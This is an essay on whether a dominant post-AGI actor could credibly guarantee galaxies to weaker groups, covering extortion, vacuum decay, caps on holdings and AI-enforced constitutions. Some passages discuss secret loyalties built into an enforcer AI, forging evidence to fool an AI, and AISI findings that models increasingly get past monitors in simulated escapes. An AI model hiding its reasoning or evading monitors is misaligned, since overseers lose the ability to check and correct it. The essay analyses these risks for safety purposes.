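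Some moral views are sensitive to threats in another way. Suppose there is a limit to how good the future can be, beyond which more happy lives add nothing. If we add good and bad things into one total, the huge surplus of good can offset a few atrocities, and Forethought expects such a future to go well unless bad things weigh very heavily. But if we count good and bad separately, extra happiness can't make up for an atrocity once the good has reached its limit. A universe with many galaxies would easily reach that limit, so every threat carried out would be a pure loss.

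Nobody has a good estimate of x. Forethought says that it has not looked into threats closely and that little public writing on them exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. Threats can do harm even when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

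### Why secure holders can threaten more freely

Extortionists have a commitment problem of their own. Once Bob has refused, mistreating the animals would use up Alice's resources and gain her nothing, so he may not believe she will do it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could make their threats credible by modifying themselves or making binding commitments.

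On Earth, an extortionist also has to worry that somebody will come after her. Suppose Alice demands 10 units, and carrying out her threat would cost her 5. If Bob gives in with probability q, she expects to gain

10q − 5(1 − q),

which is positive if q is above one third. If Bob's allies could respond with an attack that cost her 12 whether he paid or not, she could never come out ahead. But if nobody can get through her defences, she has no attack to fear. The others could stop trading with her, which would deter her only if she needed their trade.

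Bob could try to convince everyone that he never gives in, so that threatening him wouldn't be worthwhile. But if Alice misjudged him, or had already bound herself to go ahead with the threat, he would have to let the animals suffer, and he couldn't send anyone to rescue them.

A kind grantor would be an obvious target for extortion, because it cares about what happens in other people's galaxies. A recipient with no chance of defeating the grantor in war might still get more galaxies by threatening to fill its own with suffering. This is also a threat-enhancing effect, and a weapons inspection would not reveal it.

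Distance makes extortion slow, because a demand sent to Andromeda could not bring a reply for five million years. The people there could also refuse to listen. The most dangerous time may therefore be before anyone leaves the solar system, which is when Forethought expects most bargaining over galaxies to happen. While everyone is still here, a group could make demands in person and threaten to do something terrible once it was out of reach.

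A law against extortion would be difficult to write. Legal systems punish many threats, particularly threats of violence, but Forethought observes that they still allow some threats to destroy value. If Alice is legally free to keep animals in misery, her threat to do so may look like ordinary hard bargaining. Even a well-written law would need someone who could enforce it inside her territory.

### Cruelty that nobody can stop

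A group could also cause great suffering without wanting anything from outsiders. By 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year, mostly without any wish to hurt them. Forethought has a similar worry about digital minds. A group might create servants whose lives were bad and design them never to complain. Many oppressed people have improved their position through protests and strikes, but these servants could do neither.

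Outsiders can sometimes stop cruelty on Earth because few countries can keep a determined enemy out. NATO could force Yugoslav troops to leave Kosovo because its aircraft could reach them. Defences that could keep a greedy grantor out of a galaxy would also keep out rescuers.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers factions that agree on rules for distant galaxies and then send inspectors to check on each other. He asks what would stop a galaxy from destroying the inspectors. The others could demand proof that the inspectors were unharmed, but he doubts that anyone could verify it. Negotiations would also be extremely slow. A congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, would need about 110 million years to hear from its most distant members and send back its decisions.

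Tomasik thinks a balanced mixture of factions in every galaxy might work better. People who wanted to prevent suffering would then live close enough to those who didn't mind it to keep them in check. But the factions would lose the protection from conquest that separate blocks of galaxies would give them. Tomasik accepts that one faction might wipe out another and that the rest of the supercluster might never be able to confirm it.

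The grantor could deny a share to any group that seemed cruel, but it would have to predict how each group would behave for billions of years. Tomasik doubts whether complex digital minds that keep learning can reliably preserve their goals for so long. A group that was gentle when it left Earth could become cruel later, when nobody could stop it.

### Disasters that could spread across galaxies

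Some dangers don't require cruelty. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, has listed disasters that could begin in one star system and destroy civilisation throughout a galaxy. Stone worries most about vacuum decay, self-replicating spacecraft, contagious ideas and faster-than-light travel.

Physicists call the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space the *vacuum*. Ours might be a *false vacuum*, which is stable against small disturbances but has more energy than another possible state. The essay *Destroying the universe* compares *vacuum decay*, the change to the lower-energy state, to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Making a bubble's surface takes energy and filling its volume releases energy, so small bubbles vanish but any bubble above a critical size keeps growing. A bubble of the lower-energy state would expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything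 in its path, with almost no warning.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, report the views of 20 physicists, out of 105 experts they had identified. On average, the 20 gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is false. Eleven gave a zero percent chance that, if it is false, arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Four of them argued that if anything could trigger it, this would already have happened in the universe's long and violent history. Five gave a chance of 90 percent or more, because they thought a sufficiently determined civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow.

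Stone and colleagues give an average of 18.8 percent for this second question. But five answers of at least 90 percent would bring the average of 20 answers to at least 22.5 percent, so one of their figures must be wrong. The average is not very informative anyway, because most answers are at one extreme or the other.

*Destroying the universe* estimates a 25 percent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. One route would disturb the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. The disturbance would contain less than a kilojoule of energy, about a quarter of a food calorie, but the civilisation would have to arrange a large number of particles extremely precisely. Another route would use microscopic black holes and might require machinery on the scale of a galaxy.

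Self-replicating spacecraft are much less speculative. The probes proposed for settling other galaxies would already copy themselves, and a hostile version could search for inhabited planets and attack them. Stone thinks hostile probes might be fairly easy to defend against unless they had first multiplied in empty territory.

The danger from contagious ideas is harder to define. Stone means information that could ruin a civilisation or persuade it to abandon its moral goals, and suspects that nobody could ever prove that none exists. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that some worlds could survive by cutting off communication with the others, but that some information would probably still get through, just as totalitarian states in the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio.

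Faster-than-light travel would require something like a wormhole or a warp drive, and nobody knows whether either is possible. If either were, distance would no longer protect anyone, because an attacker could arrive before the light that would have revealed its approach.

Stone guesses that at least half of all such hazards are still undiscovered. Depending on the day, Stone puts the chance that these hazards are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. The range is wide mostly because so little is known, but even 20 percent is high for a disaster on this scale.

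### How small risks add up

Suppose there are 1,000 independent holders, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing a disaster that destroys all of them. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

The table shows how this changes with the number of holders.

| Independent holders | Chance of disaster in one century | Chance of disaster in 10,000 years |
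|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | more than 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 63% | almost certain |

Each of 1,000 holders would need a risk of less than about one in a trillion per century to keep the total risk below one percent over a billion years. There could also be far more holders than groups, because each of the hundred groups would own about 16 million galaxies, and settlements that could not consult each other might act independently.

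More settlements protect against smaller disasters, since survivors in one place can rebuild another, but each settlement could also cause a disaster that destroys them all. Ord illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers, in which each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one in a million chance of destroying everybody's. The risk of losing everything is then about 10 percent per century with one planet, falls to a minimum of about seven in a million with six, and rises to 63 percent with a million.

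These calculations assume that the disaster is possible. If there is a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay, the risk from it cannot exceed 25 percent, however many holders there are and however long they last. A bubble of true vacuum also could not reach everyone, because cosmic expansion would already have carried some galaxies out of its range.

### Remedies that make recipients dependent again

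*Destroying the universe* concludes that if vacuum decay is possible and somebody could trigger it, people should not settle space without rules. Stone has considered several remedies, most of which would give somebody power over the recipients.

One safeguard is a cap on holdings, set below the resources that a disaster would require. A limit of one galaxy each might stop anyone from building galaxy-sized machinery to make microscopic black holes. It would do nothing about contagious ideas, and it might not prevent the other route to vacuum decay, since the essay estimates that a particle accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon could reach the necessary energy. A cap too high to prevent the disaster could make it more likely by increasing the number of holders. If the cap split 1,000 holdings into 10,000 and each new holder was as dangerous as the old ones, the risk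 per century would rise from 9.5 to 63 percent.

The cap also needs an enforcer. A single party could be allowed to own more than the limit, so that it can defeat anyone else who exceeds it. But the recipients would then depend on this party as completely as they had depended on the grantor. It might become corrupt or its values might change, and because it would have more resources than anyone else, it would also have the greatest ability to cause a disaster.

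The holders could instead police each other by agreeing to act together against anyone who broke the cap. No single party would then be in charge, but the holders could enforce the cap only if together they could conquer a galaxy. With that much power, they might also rob a member that had done nothing wrong.

Built-in monitoring would avoid the need to invade. Every settlement's infrastructure could include a system that recognised preparations for a known disaster, and recipients could otherwise run their own affairs. An alarm would be little use if help was millions of years away, so the system would also need the power to stop the preparations. Like the AI guardian that Forethought proposes for every probe, it would leave recipients dependent on anyone who could change its rules. It would also have to recognise hazards that nobody had discovered when the probes left.

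A more extreme solution is to let people live only in virtual worlds, with no way to affect the universe outside. They could not trigger vacuum decay, but whoever ran the machines would have complete power over them.

Agreement in values is the only one of these remedies that requires no force, but Forethought doubts that people's values will converge in general. It gives the analogy of two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today have not walked far, and many of the things they agree on, such as health and wealth, are useful for almost any purpose.

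To prevent these disasters, though, the holders would only have to agree not to risk destroying everything. That is much more plausible, since most goals require the universe to go on existing. But a group that knew of enormous suffering in galaxies it could not enter might decide that destroying everything was the lesser evil. Stone considers ending such suffering the most likely motive for deliberately causing one of these disasters. If so, making cruel holders impossible to conquer would also make others more likely to try to destroy them along with everyone else.

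### Would a single controller be safer?

If the grantor kept all the recipients weak, it could stop them from threatening each other and step in wherever one of them was cruel. But the grantor might be cruel itself, and nobody could stop it. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, and the grantor spent just over one percent of its nine tenths on creating suffering, that suffering would outweigh everything good in the universe.

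Disasters that spread across galaxies are a better argument for central control. In the example with 1,000 holders, a single controller would be safer unless it was about 950 times as likely to cause a disaster as each of them. It might be unusually reckless, with nobody able to warn it against a dangerous experiment, but 950 times is a wide margin. If such disasters are possible, a grantor could reasonably refuse to let recipients do whatever they liked, even if it didn't want to take anything back.

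However, a single owner would not necessarily control everything it owned. The grantor would keep nearly 15 billion galaxies, most of them too far away for it to supervise. Settlements there could drift apart in their values or make the same mistakes as independent recipients, so the grantor would need safeguards in its own galaxies too. If those safeguards worked without its supervision, they could also work in the recipients' galaxies, and the grantor would not need the power to take those galaxies back.

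## Can the dominant actor bind itself so that recipients need no power?

A grantor that wanted to give up the power to take shares back could not do so just by announcing it because, as Hobbes said of sovereigns, an actor that can make any law can also repeal it. The grantor would have to set up something that would stop it later, even if it had changed its mind. Rulers have tried to do this with parliaments and courts, and some writers think an AI could do it far more reliably. If they are right, recipients could be secure without weapons or a remote galaxy.

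### Why institutions fail to hold rulers

An institution can hold a ruler to a deal by letting the other side make some of the decisions. Meng and colleagues point out that this changes who has to act. Without a legislature, people who want part of the budget have to threaten a revolt each time. If they have seats in one, they get their part every year unless the ruler makes the effort to take the decision back. Courts can also deter a ruler from breaking a deal. Even dictators sometimes obey judges who rule against them, because investors prefer countries with some rule of law and because obedience makes the regime look legitimate.

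A dominant actor needs neither investors nor legitimacy. Courts have had more success where a stronger power stood behind them, but a dominant actor has no stronger power above it. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party ran the states of the US South as one-party regimes, largely by keeping people from voting. But when the Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, it had the federal government behind it, and the consequences of defying the ruling were too serious for those states.

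Meng and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which a ruler can make believable promises through institutions only if those institutions are already strong. Where they are weak, he can easily close the legislature, fill the high court with loyalists or rig the next election, so nobody believes his promises. Parties that existed before the regime took power have a base of their own and can constrain him, but parties that a sitting president creates are usually his personal instruments. An institution that a grantor founded after becoming dominant would start out the same way.

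Strong institutions can fail in the opposite way, by giving away more than the ruler intended. In a model by Fearon and Francois, elites let the people vote but write a constitution that protects their own privileges. The people respect those privileges as long as the elites can stage a coup. After many years out of power, the elites lose their influence in the army, and the people can rewrite the constitution. Elites who foresee this *snowball effect* may refuse to negotiate at all. A grantor might fear that recipients who had a say over their own shares would eventually get a say over the nine tenths it kept.

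A ruler can also sabotage an institution while setting it up. Meng and colleagues explain this with a model that Robert Powell published in 2021. The ruler offers a challenger a permanent share of the budget, but it becomes permanent only if the deal survives while they put it into effect, and the ruler is free to undermine it during that time. Paine (2024), in *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing*, says that this makes the commitment problem deeper than in earlier models, which assumed that a reform would take effect once conceded. Sudan's generals, for example, promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but staged a coup in 2021.

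Suppose the grantor values a share at 10 and loses 0.1 by attempting sabotage. The attempt is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 percent chance of success. Powell's challenger can protect himself by turning down a deal that the ruler could easily sabotage. Recipients with no power would have no better alternative, so they would accept even a deal they expected to fail, and the grantor would not need to offer a better one.

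### An AI that enforces the rules

Parliaments and courts consist of people, whom a ruler can bribe, frighten or replace. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could uphold a set of rules indefinitely. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill summarises their argument using the case of a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The result is an *AI-enforced constitution*, a set of rules that AI systems are built to enforce, even against the actor who created the rules.

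The dominant power begins by training an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal. For the hundred groups, the main rule might be that nobody, including the grantor, may enter or take a group's share without its consent. The simplest way for the grantor to keep access to the shares would be to write an exception into the constitution, such as one for emergencies that lets the grantor decide what counts as an emergency. It could also train the AI to settle doubtful cases by asking what the grantor had intended, or to have a secret loyalty that could not be detected by reading the constitution.

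Next, the AI needs the means of enforcement. It could run the government itself, or the grantor could design all military and police robots to obey the constitution, consult the AI in disputes and stop anyone from building forces that did not obey the constitution. The grantor actually loses its power at this step, so it would gain the most here by holding something back. One hidden factory that could build more factories might be enough to regain power, as might control over the enforcer's electricity or chip supply. To rule this out, the AI would have to watch every place where somebody could build an army, and most of those places would belong to the grantor. A grantor that meant to guarantee only a tenth of its resources could therefore have to let the AI guard the other nine tenths as well.

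The third step is to store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. If the grantor owned all the storage sites, it could alter every copy. Recipients could easily detect this with a hash, a common kind of digital fingerprint that reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. Altering even one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, so a group that had written down the original 64 characters could later check that a copy was genuine. This check would show only that the file had not changed, not that the AI had the right goal in the first place or that the robots outside were obeying it.

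The AIs that carry out the constitution will change as they learn, so the last step is to reload the original from time to time and have it check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution, though Madison and Hamilton themselves disagreed in 1791 about whether it allowed a national bank. The original would know about later events only from the evidence available to it after it was reloaded. If the grantor controlled that evidence, it could forge records showing that a group had attacked first and get the original to approve seizing the group's share. The original might also have to judge systems that had become much more capable than itself and could deceive it.

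An AI-enforced constitution could end Hobbes's regress, in which each judge needs another judge above it, because an AI whose only goal was to enforce the rules would not need anyone to make it do so. But someone would first have to establish that the AI had no other goal.

### Agreements made before anyone dominates

A grantor has no selfish reason to accept any of this once it has won, but rivals who don't yet know which of them will win do. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If one gains a decisive advantage, it will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1. They could instead agree beforehand that each will get 5,000.

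The paper assumes that both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so that going from 100 units to 1,000 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A side with a chance p of winning then values the gamble as much as a guaranteed

10,000ᵖ × 1¹⁻ᵖ = 10,000ᵖ units.

With even odds this is 100, one-fiftieth of the 5,000 it would get from an even split. The table applies the same formula to other odds.

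| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

An even split is possible until one side's chance of becoming dominant reaches about 92 percent. Above that, the weaker side can still bargain for a smaller share, but its bargaining power falls sharply as the other side's dominance becomes certain. Once one side is dominant, the other can no longer bargain and gets only what the dominant side chooses to give.

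These figures depend heavily on what the rivals want. A side that valued every unit equally would value an even chance of getting 10,000 units at about 5,000, so it would gain almost nothing from the split unless the deal also avoided a destructive war. Such a side would have the least interest in an early deal and would be the most likely to take shares back later.

An early deal still has to hold after one side pulls ahead. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, watching each other and retaliating against small breaches, so that neither ever got far enough ahead to win outright. The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals similarly relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both sides vulnerable. But one side could secretly build whatever it needed to pull ahead. This method can prevent either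 side from becoming dominant, but it stops working once one of them is.

The sides could also make shorter agreements, dividing only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiating again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica would be worth. But whichever side is stronger at renewal will get better terms, and if both sides expect this, they may race to become the stronger one.

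Forethought also proposes self-commitment devices, some of which could work even for an actor that was already dominant. The grantor could give an AI control over systems that would damage the grantor's own property if the grantor broke the agreement. Suppose the grantor has 90 units, each of a hundred groups has 0.1, and the AI would destroy twice as much as the grantor took. The grantor would then lose 0.2 units for taking one share and 20 for taking all hundred. Because the penalty grows with the theft, it could deter the grantor from taking everything at once, which a boycott cannot do. The AI wouldn't need an army that could defeat the grantor, but it would have to treat any attempt to disconnect it as a breach, and a false alarm could destroy a great deal for nothing. Forethought worries that the other side could find it hard to tell whether the device would do what its owner promised.

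The most ambitious proposal is for the rivals to jointly build an impartial army, controlled by AI systems, that would enforce the agreement against either of them. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers. A world police force strong enough to matter would be the most valuable thing in politics to capture. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would have designed it, and each would have the skill to find the other's back doors and a strong reason to look. It is fairly unsure whether such a deal would be possible, though more hopeful than not.

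This would be a much better origin for an enforcer than being built by the grantor. But two great powers might design it to protect only each other. The hundred groups would be safe only if they took part in the negotiations, or if one of the great powers insisted that the enforcer protect them too.

### Promises through people the weaker side trusts

AI companies face a similar problem when they want to make promises to their own AI systems, which are the weaker party. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* considers a company that offers an AI a reward for being safe and useful over a few years. The AI cannot sign a contract or sue, so it has no reason to believe the offer.

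Under the proposed solution, the company signs contracts with people the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company, and the company agrees to pay that person if the AI keeps its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably. The person separately promises the AI to spend the payment as it asks. If the company doesn't pay, the person can sue and spend any settlement in the same way. The AI has to trust these people and the courts that protect their rights, but not the company. It can reduce its risk by choosing many people in different countries.

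Commenters on the proposal object that the AI can't tell whether the contracts exist, because the company controls everything the AI sees and could invent them. The proposal's author admits having no clever answer, but thinks the AI's ability to tell depends on how much freedom it has. A company that filters everything an AI reads could easily forge an email from a trusted person. Forging a video call with that person would be much harder if the AI could freely browse the internet during the call. But that freedom would also make the AI harder for people to monitor.

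The legal half of this scheme would fail under a dominant actor, since it needs courts that the company has to obey. The proposal acknowledges that a consolidation of power could destroy the legal system. The commenters' objection also applies, almost unchanged, to the hundred groups. If everything the groups know about their enforcer comes from the grantor, they are in the same position as the AI with the forged email. People they trusted could help if those people were free to go and check on the enforcer.

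### What recipients would have to check

Before relying on an enforcer, the groups would need to know that its rules are the agreed ones, that enforcing them is its only goal, that no forces exist outside its control and that nobody can change it later. They could check the rules by reading them. To check its goal, they would need their own experts and AI tools, with full access to the enforcer's weights and training records. To look for hidden forces, they would need inspectors throughout the grantor's territory.

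Verification doesn't require weapons. One inspection could serve all hundred groups, and a team of experts wouldn't alarm any of them. But inspectors need access, which the grantor could refuse until the enforcer was strong enough to guarantee it. A sincere grantor would have good reason to let them in, because they might find mistakes that would defeat its purpose. If an insincere grantor shut them out, the groups would learn that they were in danger but could do nothing about it. Verification can therefore help a sincere grantor make the shares secure, but it can't force an insincere one to do so.

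Passing an inspection is also weaker evidence if the grantor can select what the inspectors see. Suppose the groups think the enforcer is equally likely to be genuine or a sham, and that a genuine one always passes. If a sham would fail nine times out of ten, a pass raises the chance that the enforcer is genuine to 91 percent. If the grantor selects the evidence so that a sham would fail only one time in ten, a pass raises that chance to 53 percent.

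#### How far verification has come

The closest thing to such inspections today is outside evaluation of AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has done some of the most detailed work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout the company's models' behaviour is very unlikely and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The second claim comes closest to the recipients' worry about a secret loyalty, and it takes up less than one of the report's more than sixty pages on misalignment.

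In METR's response, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The models' limited capability would not reassure recipients, because an enforcer that could restrain a dominant actor would have to be extremely capable. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

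On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their conclusions (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In October, METR also used extensive internal data to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it published its findings in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

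The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Recipients in the same position would have to trust the inspectors instead of the grantor, which would be an improvement only if they had chosen the inspectors.

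Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. The point about authority seems right, although METR's November findings show that an evaluator without such authority can still publicly disagree with the company it evaluates. Removing METR would also hurt Anthropic because it has to worry about customers, competitors and governments, none of which a dominant actor would have.

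Better access doesn't help much if nobody can understand what they see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When AISI told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of these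 changes came faster than the institute had expected.

If this trend continues, the systems strong enough to act as enforcers will be among the hardest to check. A simpler enforcer would be easier to understand but also easier for the grantor to fool. However, companies build today's models to be useful and to keep up with competitors, whereas an enforcer's designers could put transparency first. MacAskill thinks future methods for reading an AI's weights could make verification possible in principle. A dominant actor would have no competitors to keep up with, so it could spend a century developing those methods before binding itself, but recipients would have to rely on its word until then.

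### When nobody can change the rules

An enforcer that worked perfectly would also preserve every mistake in its rules. If a constitution had a hundred provisions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing a serious error, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one. Some errors might not look like errors at first. For example, the rule that nobody may enter a group's share without its consent would also protect an owner who filled a galaxy with miserable digital servants.

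Forethought worries that people will make permanent deals before they are wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A group that signed away part of its galaxies in the first years of advanced AI might regret it for far longer. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit early on, perhaps to a tenth of what they will eventually own, and letting a later court or AI cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made.

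But any way of correcting mistakes could also help the grantor take shares back. If a court could cancel unwise grants, the grantor would only have to persuade it that giving away a tenth of the universe was unwise. If the grantor and two thirds of the groups could amend the constitution together, they could divide the remaining groups' shares among themselves. Giving every group a veto over amendments would prevent that, but the owner of the miserable servants would then veto any amendment to help them.

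The constitution could require an owner's consent for any change to who owns what, and a large majority for changes to the other rules. This seems the most promising arrangement, but the two kinds of change are not sharply distinct. A rule that let each group use only one percent of its energy would take away most of what the group had without changing who owned it.

The grantor could instead test the constitution for a hundred years before making it permanent, which would probably reveal many errors. But the recipients would have no real guarantee during the trial, and the grantor would have a hundred years to sabotage the deal, as in Powell's model. Even if it didn't plan to do so at the start, it might find in year 80 that it no longer wanted to go ahead.

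An enforcer strong enough to stop the grantor would probably be too strong for anybody to stop, so it would become the new dominant actor. If its builders gave it the right goal, the hundred groups would be much better off than under the grantor, because the enforcer would gain nothing by taking a share and could not grow bored or greedy. Republicans who accept publicly known and reliable rules as a form of control might say that nobody dominated the groups any more. Those who think the people affected must have control would object unless the groups could help amend the rules.

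If the builders got the enforcer's goal slightly wrong, the grantor and the recipients would be equally helpless. For example, an AI whose goal was to minimize breaches of the constitution might keep everyone too weak to commit one. Building several enforcers separately would make one mistake less likely to affect them all, but they might disagree about what the rules meant and fight over it.

The builders could also include an off switch for the enforcer that worked only if the grantor and, say, ninety of the groups agreed. The grantor would have plenty of time to try to win over ninety groups. Since it would still own nine tenths of everything, turning the enforcer off would probably make it dominant again. The groups would have reason to agree only if they feared the enforcer more than the grantor.
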